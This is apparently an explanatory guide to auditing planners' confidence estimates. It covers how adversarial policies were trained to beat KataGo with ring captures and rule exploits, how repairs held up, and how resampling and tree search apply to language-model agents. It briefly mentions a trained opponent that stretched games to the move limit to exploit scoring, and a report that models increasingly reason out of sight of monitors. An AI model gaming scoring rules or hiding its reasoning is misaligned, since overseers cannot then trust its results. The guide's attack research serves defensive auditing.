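Suppose a planner plays 30 games without draws.

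| Predicted chance of winning | Games | Wins | Share won | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The last column is for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, with a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. In the top group, each win adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each loss adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for a total of 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.5. The score for all 30 games is (2.5 + 2.4 + 2.2) / 30, or about 0.237.

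If the planner had predicted 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, its score would have been 0.220, so poor calibration accounts for 0.017 of its actual score. If it had predicted 0.533 every time, the overall share of wins, its score would have been 0.249. Those predictions would have been perfectly calibrated on these games but unable to distinguish good positions from bad ones. The Brier score therefore measures both calibration and how well the predictions separate wins from losses, and we still need the groups to tell which of the two made a score worse.

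Ten games per group are too few for a firm conclusion, because a planner with a true 90% chance of winning would still win seven or fewer of ten games about 7% of the time. Small groups are also a problem in larger tests. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) tests a predictor for a Chinese card game and reports a Brier score of 0.205 on 4,784 cases. The predictions mostly matched the results, and the largest differences were in the high-probability groups, which had few cases.

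A planner can also predict winners well but estimate probabilities poorly. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* compared search values from unfinished games with the games' eventual results. In games with a winner, the search favoured that player over 98% of the time at both an early and a late stage of training. Yet the Brier score improved from 0.444 to 0.193 between those stages. The two stages used different sets of games, so easier positions may explain some of the improvement.

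If a program resigns whenever it predicts a loss, every such prediction will appear correct, which makes a calibration test circular. The same chess system avoids this by choosing 20% of its games in advance and never resigning in them. It counts how often it draws or wins these games after the point where it would have resigned, and allows resignation only if this rate is, with reasonable confidence, no more than 2.5%.

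The auditor should also check that the displayed value is meant to be a probability. The chess system's search multiplies values by 0.99 for each move by either player, to favour quicker wins. A certain win 20 moves into the tree therefore enters the root average as about 0.82 instead of 1. Comparing that average with game results would understate the planner's confidence.

### What a self-play win rate means

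A network that learns from self-play learns how games between similar players end. A participant in *On the accuracy of winrates* explained that AlphaGo Zero's win rate is meant to be the share of games it would win against itself from a given position. This can differ from the result of perfect play and from its chance of winning against another opponent.

This can legitimately make the tests in this section disagree. White has a forced win in C.3, so the solver's correct answer is 1. But if KataGo plays both sides and never finds K1, White may well lose most of the games. A win rate below 0.4 could then be well calibrated for self-play but far too low for perfect play. Part of AlphaZero's larger value error in Boige and colleagues' study may have the same cause, since AlphaZero learned from games in which both sides made mistakes.

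The way a program plays its training games also affects its value estimates. Lc0's training games include deliberate random moves, some of them blunders, which can change the result. Leela Chess Zero reports that the developers adjusted both the amount of randomness and the recorded results to make the predicted chances of a win, draw and loss more realistic.

Predictions for strong engines still need adjusting for human players, who make more mistakes and draw less often. When the developers introduced their rating adjustment in 2023, recent Lc0 networks gave the starting position about a 58% chance of a draw. In an example from *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, setting the players' rating to 2800, the level of the world's best humans, lowered the predicted chance of a draw throughout the game. Giving Black a 100-point rating advantage then raised Black's predicted chances. Leela Chess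 Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) describes a bug that made the adjustment too small for networks that predict many draws.

An auditor should test calibration against the opponents and search budgets that matter for the planned use. A planner that wins 80% of its games against beginners from positions it rates at 50% doesn't necessarily have a faulty value network. Good calibration in self-play is also weak evidence of good calibration against an opponent who deliberately looks for the planner's weaknesses.

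### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Even if each action's estimate is right on average, the highest estimate tends to be too high. Suppose 20 actions are all worth exactly 0.50, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will almost always be above 0.50, since the chance that all 20 errors are negative is about one in a million.

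The average size of this bias is the standard deviation multiplied by the expected maximum of that many standard normal values.

| Equally good actions | Expected maximum | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.13 |

With 20 actions, the one with the highest estimate will therefore show a value of about 0.59 on average, although its true value is 0.50. An auditor who tests only the values of chosen actions might blame the network for an overestimate caused by the selection. To check, the auditor can use one set of estimates to choose the action and another set, with independent errors, to estimate its value. Rerunning the search with a new random seed makes only the search's random errors independent, because the same network will produce the same errors again.

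The errors of a single network are usually correlated, which makes the bias smaller. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the bias with 20 actions falls to about 0.05. Large differences between the true values also reduce the bias, because a bad action is unlikely to look best by luck.

When it is the planner's turn, minimax search passes the highest estimate up the tree, including its upward bias. Averaging all 20 estimates equally would remove this bias, giving 0.50 on average. But when the actions differ in value, averaging underestimates the position. For example, if one action is worth 0.60 and nine are worth 0.40, the position is worth 0.60 to a player who chooses correctly, but the plain average is 0.42.

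The PUCT rule produces a value between the plain average and the maximum. As the search gives more visits to the best-looking action, the average moves towards that action's value. If 80% of the visits go to an action worth 0.60 and the rest average 0.40, the overall average is 0.56. Some of the selection bias also returns, although later visits dilute a lucky first evaluation. Coulom's 2006 paper *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* proposed making this change explicit, with a rule that moves gradually from averaging to minimax as the number of simulations grows.

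In a two-player game, minimax also takes the lowest estimate on the opponent's turn, and that estimate tends to be too low. If the planner has 20 actions, the opponent has 20 replies to each, and all 400 resulting positions are equally good, the same errors make the final value about 0.05 too low instead of 0.09 too high. Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating between the highest and lowest estimates may help explain why their simple training method remained stable, though they didn't test the idea. A planner without an opponent takes the highest estimate at every step, so its errors can't cancel in this way.

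## Searching for positions where the display is confident and wrong

Testing a planner's predictions on its own games can miss a serious fault if the positions that trigger it almost never arise in those games. The fault may not be visible in the display either, because the raw value, search value and visit counts can all favor the same mistake. KataGo has the best-documented fault of this kind. It can estimate a 99% chance of winning a game of Go when a beginner could see that it is about to lose a large group of stones.

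### Why agreement within a tree is weak evidence

A search with 10,000 visits may look like 10,000 opinions, but one network supplies them all. Suppose each evaluation has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two evaluations have a correlation of ρ. The average of n evaluations then has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging removes independent errors, but it can't reduce the total below σ × √ρ. The table uses σ = 0.10.

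| Evaluations averaged | Typical error if independent | Typical error if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.071 |

A lower confidence bound does not account for this shared error. In the last row, a bound with z = 3 would be only about 0.002 below the search value, although the typical error is more than 30 times that gap.

More visits help once the search reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, such as those after the capture, but reaching them may take a very long time.

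### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such faults in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first posted in 2022) by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights.

The opponent started with random weights and learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only its own moves as training examples. Before each move, it ran a tree search that selected its own moves with a version of the PUCT rule and sampled KataGo's moves from KataGo's priors. It therefore learned what works against KataGo rather than against a copy of itself. Because a beginner would lose every game to the full program, training began with early, weak KataGo networks and moved to stronger ones whenever the opponent won often enough. By the end, it was playing a strong network that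 used 131,072 visits per move.

The first successful opponent won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting it to pass too early. KataGo treated some stray enemy stones in its territory as dead, but the rules in use counted them as alive, so the territory was worth nothing. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only three of them. The opponent's network predicted that it would win 98.6% of the games, and it won 98.8%. A neural network could therefore evaluate these positions accurately if it had trained on them.

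Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The opponent then lost all 1,000 test games, so they trained a new one against the repaired program. The new opponent learned to surround and capture a large ring of KataGo's stones, which also worked against the unrepaired version.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's wins |
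|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo probably surpasses the best humans with little more than a hundred visits, and 10 million can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The opponent, by contrast, ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server. Training it took a substantial amount of computing, about 14% of what KataGo's network had needed, but the attack didn't require a stronger Go player.

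### Why a ring of stones causes trouble

A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, meaning the last empty point next to it. David Wu suspects that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone. If the group forms a ring, the information could travel around it without the network detecting that it has returned to the start. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

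Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself matters by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and didn't change the best moves or any group's liberties. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring triggers the error, though it doesn't show that Wu's explanation is right.

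### What an auditor would have seen

One game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail shows how little warning the display would give. KataGo played Black, using 1,600 visits per move and the rule against early passing.

Before move 10, KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. White had opened with several poor moves, and a strong human would also have preferred Black, so an auditor would have had no reason to question the estimate.

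At move 20, White began a sequence that left it with a small group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded the group and built a large lead elsewhere. In games like this one, KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically rises above 99% and stays there for most of the game. An auditor who inspected a decision at this stage would probably have found that the raw value and search value agreed closely.

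Starting at move 74, White took more than 100 moves to surround the black ring, using the apparently dead stones to help. KataGo could still have saved the ring and won easily, so its 99% was a reasonable estimate under perfect play but a badly wrong forecast of how KataGo would do against this opponent.

At move 189, KataGo missed its last chance to save the ring. After that, its high win estimate was wrong in both senses. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's win estimate stays high even many moves after it can no longer avoid losing. The estimate usually collapses shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

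Most methods for choosing decisions to review would have skipped this game's critical moves. When nearly every reasonable action appears to win, their values are close and the network's top choice probably matches the search's. The mistake that decides the game comes before the value estimate collapses, as it did in AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol. In 25 games against an earlier version of the opponent, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the ring could be captured. In 25 games where KataGo had 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. An auditor should therefore work backwards from the collapse to the last position where the losing side still had a winning move.

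### More search and second opinions

To measure how much search KataGo needed, Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which it had missed its last chance and searched them again with larger budgets.

| Visits | 1,600 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions where a winning move ranked first | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Search clearly helps in these positions, which came from games against the earlier opponent. The fully trained opponent set deeper traps. In five positions from games it won against KataGo running at a million visits, search didn't find a winning move even with a billion visits.

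A second Go program isn't necessarily an independent check. The opponent had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that are probably superhuman. Human players have since used the same idea against several other programs. Different teams trained these programs, but they used similar methods and games that rarely contain rings, so the programs learned a similar error.

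The opponent's value network is a better comparison because it was trained on many of these positions. In the ring games, its predictions were less confident than KataGo's and changed more slowly. It could still be wrong about ordinary positions, so when the two networks disagree, an auditor should check the position rather than trust either one. In Go, a person or a simple program can do this by counting a group's liberties and playing out the capture.

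### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. Wu chose many of these positions by hand and included contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original opponent won only 5.9% of games against a new KataGo network without search, and none of 400 games when KataGo searched.

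But when Wang and colleagues resumed training the opponent against the repaired networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. It still captured rings, in slightly different arrangements.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested KataGo's later repairs and two others. For one, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest opponent and then training the opponent to beat the new KataGo. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, which might have explained its trouble with rings.

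The table shows how newly trained opponents did against each repaired network at 65,536 visits per move. Their training compute is given as a share of the repaired network's and includes the compute used to train the earlier versions they started from.

| Repaired network | Opponent's training compute | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more positions added | 9% | 56% |
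| KataGo after nine rounds | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 78% |

The second row is the most useful for auditors. In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of the new opponents to KataGo's training. Against the May network, one opponent's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other's fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. A test using only those opponents would have suggested that the repair had worked. Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent, which used a larger, more elongated ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

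The opponent whose win rate fell to zero found a different fault. It got KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit, with KataGo predicting that it could capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position made that recapture illegal, which brought a dead enemy group back to life. Wu later found that the network's predictions in these positions hardly changed under different repetition rules. That comparison doesn't require a trained opponent, but someone first has to know which positions to try.

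The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. A separately trained opponent won 81% of games against the final network at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The training also weakened the network, which lost 66% of its games against the KataGo network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, which limited how many rounds were practical.

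The vision transformer's 78% comes with a caveat, because it was trained briefly and its opponent was trained for much longer. Even so, the original opponent, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, so convolution can't be the only cause. A hybrid of convolution and a transformer may help somewhat. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), it reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24% on 24 recorded games. But those games are a fixed test, and KataGo's repairs also did well on fixed tests.

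More search lowered the opponents' win rates in both studies, but inefficiently. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo needed more extra visits against the strongest opponents than it needed to overcome a copy of itself with a fixed budget, even though those opponents were much weaker at ordinary Go.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's networks have changed a lot since those tests. The project released a larger type of network in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues didn't attack because their software would have needed changes to run it. According to KataGo's training site, the first transformers joined the main training run in August 2026, and a transformer is now the project's strongest confidently rated network.

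These networks are stronger in ordinary play, but that is little evidence of how well they handle rings. KataGo's ratings come from games between its own networks, so a weakness they all share would hardly affect the ratings. The new networks may be safer than the vision transformer from the 2024 study, since they are larger and have had far more training. The evidence from that study is a reason to test them rather than rely on results from the May 2024 network.

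### Searching for failures in an audit

An auditor can begin by training an opponent against a weak version of the planner, or one without search, and then strengthen the planner in steps. It also helps to run several searches from different starting points. Tseng and colleagues found the two-stone fault by starting from an early opponent that hadn't yet learned to attack rings. Starting from a finished ring attack produced further ring attacks but took less compute. The opponent that beat the May 2024 network needed 293 days of additional training on a single V100, an older data-centre chip, compared with 2,223 for the original.

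The auditor should check how the opponent wins before blaming the planner for its losses. During training, the opponent that found the two-stone fault learned to prolong games until they hit the move limit, where the scoring might favour it unfairly. It did this in up to 59% of games, until the researchers counted such games as losses for the opponent. An opponent might also win because it is stronger. Testing it against a modest player, as Wang's team did, helps rule this out.

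Some methods use less compute by searching for positions instead of training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for varied situations where a system does badly and needs no access to its internal design. People can also construct positions by hand. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Black can always win by answering each white threat with an obvious connection, but KataGo lost 40% of its games against itself as Black. A constructed position may never arise in a real game, so the auditor should record whether an opponent could force it.

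Once someone has independently confirmed a failure, the team can turn it into a regression test and run it on every new version. For the ring fault, a useful set would include the last position where KataGo could still win, several positions before and after it, and near-copies with the ring broken. The test should check both the chosen move and the value, because a network might choose a move that happens to save the ring while its value estimate still fails to reflect the danger. Some of the test positions should stay out of the training data, or the test may only measure whether the network has memorized them.

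After each repair, the auditor should run a new attack and state its training budget and starting point. If the attack fails, the auditor can report that it found no fault within that budget, but the fault may still exist. The auditor should also check whether the repair caused new problems. The ban on early passing made KataGo play on in positions where any move loses stones. In one, Black should have passed and won by 8.5 points, but the repaired program had to move and lost by 25.5. An opponent trained from another starting point learned to set up such positions repeatedly.

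### Are these positions too rare to matter?

Large rings are very rare in normal games. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited its trouble with large rings. The fault therefore has little effect on how far someone reviewing an ordinary game should trust a 99% estimate.

An ordinary calibration test wouldn't find such a position because it is so rare. Suppose one game in 10,000 contains one, and the planner predicts a 99% chance of winning there but loses. This adds less than 0.0001 to the average Brier score. Self-play training has the same limitation, because it gives the network almost no examples that would correct the error.

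But how often a position occurs depends on who is playing. The trained opponent still produced a ring, or a shape one stone short of a ring, in each of ten games it lost. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned to do the same by studying the opponent's games, then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo program that someone else was running on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving that program a nine-stone head start.

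For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) describes the deciding game as mostly a quiet contest for territory. The results show that a program's ordinary strength is a poor guide to how well it resists an opponent who knows its weakness, though they don't measure the exact value of the ring attack because the KataGo versions and time limits differed.

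The objection is stronger for faults that disappear at the planner's normal search budget. The two-stone attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but was much less effective with more search, so a team that always uses a large budget could reasonably give it a lower priority. The team could not dismiss the ring attack on the same grounds, because the ring attack still beat the May 2024 network in most games at 65,536 visits.

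## Applying the method to language-model agents

A Go program chooses from at most a few hundred legal moves, while a language-model agent writes its actions as text and can write almost anything. It carries out those actions with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Some of these agents still use tree search. A language model proposes a few actions, a second model or a program scores the results, and the search selects which branch to try next. An auditor can ask for most of the numbers that a Go program records, but they mean different things for a language-model agent.

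| Game planner | Language-model agent | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Action prior | How often the model proposes the action | The search can't try an action that the model never proposes |
| Raw value | A score for the state after the action | The score may measure progress instead of the chance of success |
| Search value | The average score on that branch | It inherits the scorer's errors |
| Visit count | Attempts that went through the action | Each attempt is expensive, so the counts are small |
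| Predicted next state | Usually the real result of the action | The agent may be unable to undo it |

### Tokens and actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a longer passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it, as Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token command has a probability of only 0.36, and a 40-token command only 0.13. A command may therefore have a low probability just because it is long.

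Different texts can also have the same effect. Suppose a coding agent could write the command that runs a test in three ways, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, or write a particular edit with a probability of 0.30. Running the test is the most probable action, at 0.45, even though the edit is the most probable single text.

An action can be worded in too many ways to list, so the practical method is to sample many proposals and group them by what they would do. If 9 of 20 proposals run the test, the estimated probability of running it is 0.45, with a standard error of 0.11. The sampling settings should also be logged because they affect this estimate. For example, a temperature of 0.6 sharpens a 70–30 split between two tokens to roughly 80–20, whereas Lc0's policy temperature flattens the distribution.

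A low prior can keep an action out of a language-model agent's search tree, whereas in a Go program it only delays the search of a move. If the model proposes an action 10% of the time, five independent proposals will all miss it in 59% of cases, and searching further below those five will not add it at that step. An auditor should therefore check whether the better action was in the tree before attributing a bad choice to the scores.

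### What a score measures

The scorer, often called a verifier, may be a program that runs tests or a language model that reads the log and rates it. A rating of 0.8 might mean that the agent seems to have done 80% of the work, which is different from an 80% chance of finishing it. To check whether the score can be read as a probability of success, an auditor can take 50 states from different tasks that scored about 0.8, let the agent continue from each, and count the successes. If only 20 succeed, the score is far too high as a probability.

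A value estimate that is inaccurate as a probability may still rank the branches correctly, which is enough for the search. But a developer deciding whether to trust a finished repair needs to know how likely it is to be correct. Passing tests don't settle that either, because the tests may not cover the fault.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, published in 2025, describes an agent that searches over real web pages. The agent calculates each value by averaging over several chains of reasoning from a model that reads the page. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't remove an error that the model makes in every chain. The same is true when KataGo averages thousands of evaluations from one network. The search raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on a set of web tasks by 39.7% in relative terms. This is good evidence that the values helped the agent choose between branches, but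 it doesn't show whether they were calibrated.

### Inside a software agent's tree

Many software agents work step by step without going back, and can get stuck repeating an approach that doesn't work. *SWE-Search*, also published in 2025, adds Monte Carlo tree search so that an agent repairing a large codebase can return to an earlier state and try another approach. A language model gives each state a numerical value and a written assessment, and the agent uses both to improve its later attempts.

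To resume from an earlier state, the program needs the messages and tool outputs that led there, along with the files or data as they were then. *ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that build machine-learning models, shows one way to store these. Each node keeps only the objects its own tool call produced, such as a cleaned table or a trained model. A tool can read objects from that node and its ancestors, but not from other branches, so a bad step in one branch can't corrupt another.

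They give the basic selection rule as

score = V + w × √(ln(parent visits) / N)

where V is the average value on that branch and w sets the weight of exploration, like c in the PUCT rule. Suppose a coding agent is trying to fix a crash in a date parser, with w = 0.5. The starting state has ten visits, one of which scored the state itself.

| Proposed action | Visits N | Average V | Bonus | Score |
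|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the parser | 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Run the failing test | 3 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 1.02 |
| Look for similar bugs | 1 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 1.06 |

The rule next selects the search for similar bugs, even though that action has the lowest value. This rule has no prior, so the bonus depends only on visits. Under the PUCT rule, a low prior would have reduced the bonus. The model's preferences affect planning only through which actions the model proposes.

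The choice also depends on a single score. If the evaluator had scored the third action 0.20 instead of 0.30, that action's total would have been 0.96, and the next attempt would have gone to running the test.

A developer can open any of these branches and read the command, its output and the file changes, so the states are much easier to check than MuZero's latent states. If the written assessment in a node is that the tests pass, the test output in the same node will confirm or contradict it. A query could search the tree for every such contradiction, much as the Tug of War queries looked for bases that regained health. The written assessment is also worth comparing with its score, since a model can produce a sensible criticism and an unsuitable score.

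### When the scores mislead the search

ML-Tool-Bench gives agents 61 tools and 15 data-science competitions from Kaggle. A complete solution needs at least 20 tool calls, from loading the data to writing a file of predictions. Chittepu and colleagues ran each method ten times per competition and recorded how often it produced a valid result and where that result would have ranked.

In a follow-up on six of the competitions, they used Kaggle's original data and the model GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives the medians across competitions.

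| Method | Source of the scores | Valid runs | Leaderboard percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None, because it follows a single line | 35% | 0 |
| LATS | A language model that reads the whole branch | 35% | 0 |
| Outcome rewards | A program that checks for a trained model or valid predictions | 10% | 0 |
| Stage rewards | A program that checks ten stages in order | 70% | 18.3 |
| Subtasks | A program that checks each subtask, with only the relevant tools available | 65% | 20.8 |

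The zeros mostly come from failed runs. In one competition, the subtask method produced valid results in four of ten runs and had a median percentile of 0, while outcome rewards produced valid results in six and had a median of 39.8. Failed runs seem to count as zero, so the median can be 0 even when the minority of runs that finish score well.

Chittepu and colleagues blame the poor results of LATS on inconsistent scores. They argue that the evaluator's ratings vary more as messages and data accumulate, and that the search then starts to favor failed branches over successful ones. Suppose one branch deserves a score 0.10 higher than another, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The evaluator will then rank the worse branch higher 32% of the time. Averaging four ratings of each branch would reduce this to 17%, but would require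 four times as many evaluator calls.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes several things at once. Unlike LATS, the agents with programmed rewards also received written feedback when a stage failed and a penalty for long branches. The method that used outcome rewards produced the fewest valid runs even though those rewards were perfectly repeatable, so a score has to be informative before the end of the task as well as consistent. To isolate the problem, an auditor could have the evaluator rate each saved state ten times, measure how much the ratings vary, and compare the average ratings with how often the agent finishes from those states.

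Unreliable scores can also waste a lot of money. LATS cost 3.5 times as much as the two better search methods and about ten times as much as ReAct. With GPT-4o, across all 15 competitions, the subtask method ranked 9.93 percentile points above LATS and 16.52 above ReAct. Part of its advantage comes from hiding irrelevant tools. In a separate test on five competitions, making every tool available at every stage cut the share of its runs that were valid from 80% to 30%.

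Chittepu and colleagues chose these old models partly for their price, and the scores of current models may be more consistent. An agent that wrote its own code and revised it after errors, without a tree, did better than every search method in the benchmark, so search isn't always the best use of the budget. *Moatless Tools*, from ecosyste.ms, describes a related software agent whose developer keeps the SWE-Search code in a separate project. With Claude 4 Sonnet, that agent solved 70.8% of its problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, at $0.63 each. This result doesn't measure how much tree search would have added.

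### Resampling from a chosen step

Most language models generate a single sequence of text, with no search tree to inspect. An auditor can build part of one afterwards by cutting the text off at a chosen step, letting the model continue from there many times, and counting how often each final answer occurs. The older form of Monte Carlo tree search estimated values in a similar way, by playing games to the end with random moves.

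If 70 of 100 continuations reach the correct answer, the estimated chance of success is 0.70. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 0.046, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 0.79. If 62 of 100 continuations from the next step succeed, the drop of 0.08 is about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

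Bigelow and colleagues used resampling to look for single tokens that change the outcome. They tested GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on 30 examples from each of seven tasks. The model wrote one response to each example. At every token in that response, the researchers considered up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers, which the researchers weighted by the probabilities of the text that led to them. This took about a million tokens per response.

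They then used a statistical model to find sudden changes in the distribution of answers.

| Task | Responses with at least one sudden change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Algebra word problems | 30% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 27% |
| Short stories with two possible endings | 7% |
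| Tracking coin flips | 0% |

In one question about an actress, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34. At that token, the model wrote "Mia", and almost all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Confidence in the final answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last. Checking only the last token would show the high confidence but not where the error began.

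On one physics question, the model wrote an equation that gives the correct answer, 8.9, but then answered 9.8. For the first digit, it assigned a probability of 54% to the token "9" and 29% to "8". Rerunning the model from that point would often have produced the right answer, which suggests that this error needs a different fix than choosing the wrong equation would.

A response can also be fragile without any sudden change. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance of completing a response without sampling a token that would substantially change the distribution of answers. For the coin-flip task, which had no sudden changes, that chance averaged only 20%. Small risks at many tokens can add up, as small error rates do over a game of Go.

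Single tokens are too small a unit for someone reading several thousand of them. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences instead. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. These solutions averaged 144 sentences.

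For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else. They then compared the two distributions of final answers, ignoring replacements that meant much the same as the original. Without that filter, an important sentence could look unimportant because the model nearly always wrote it again. But the filter leaves fewer samples. If only 40 of the 100 replacements differ enough in meaning, the standard error at a 70% success rate rises from 0.046 to 0.072.

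Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects on the final answer. Ordinary calculations had smaller effects, probably because an earlier plan had already made them likely. Calculations looked more important under a common alternative to resampling, in which the researchers interrupted the model and demanded an immediate answer.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the hexadecimal number 66666. It first got 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits, and its chance of eventually answering correctly fell over several sentences. At sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion led to the correct answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal the importance of that decision, because the model still had to do the calculation.

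Bogdan and colleagues released an interface that draws important sentences as larger circles, links sentences that affect one another, and lets users read the alternative continuations. They also measured which sentences the model's attention focused on, and what happened when they blocked attention to a sentence. Both measures correlated only weakly with resampling, at about 0.2 on average, so an auditor shouldn't treat a sentence's size on the display as a precise measurement of its importance.

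Testing every sentence can also produce false positives. With 144 comparisons and a 5% false-alarm rate, about seven sentences would appear to matter even if none did. It's better to find candidate sentences with one set of continuations and test them with a fresh set. Even then, the result only describes how this model continues the text at these settings. If all 100 continuations agree, they may be repeating an error from earlier in the text, as they would after "Mia".

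### Editing a step and running the agent again

A model can resample text from the preceding text alone, but rerunning an agent from an earlier point also requires restoring the pages it had opened, the files it had changed and the messages it had sent to other agents. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which saves every agent's state before each message. A user can return to a message, edit it and run the agents from there. The interface shows each new run as a column beside the old one.

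The researchers tested it with 14 people at a large technology company, using a team of five agents that had failed two web research tasks. In one task, the agents exchanged 71 messages before giving a wrong answer about a baseball player.

Six participants looked for errors, once with AGDebugger and once with a version that had no resets or overview. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before making their first edit. Five preferred the full version, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both. As in the earlier studies of explanations, people's preference for a display wasn't evidence that it had helped them find more.

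The other eight participants received a list of known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. They made 24 edits. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the web agent to sort a table first, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Participants rated the ability to reset and edit messages 4.9 out of 5, but only two of the eight got the correct answer. Both had edited messages near the beginning, which may matter because after a late edit the agents are still influenced by everything they have already written.

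Many participants couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. The agents' responses vary between runs, and an edit's effect may appear only several messages later. Suppose an agent would succeed in 20% of reruns without any edit. Someone who makes three edits that have no effect, and runs the agent once after each, has a 49% chance of seeing at least one success. A fair comparison needs several reruns with the edit and several without it, all from the same saved state.

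A failed edit doesn't disprove the diagnosis. Some participants told the web agent to visit several sites, although it could carry out only one step per instruction. Their diagnosis may have been right even though the agent couldn't follow the new message.

Some states are impossible to restore exactly. AGDebugger records the web address and position on the page, but it can't restore the internal state of a remote website or unsend an email. An auditor who plans to rerun an agent many times should use a copy of the environment where actions like sending an email have no outside effect, and should record anything the copy leaves out.

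### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. For those problems, the written steps may omit the calculation that produced the answer, just as Lc0's search tree omits the look-ahead inside its network.

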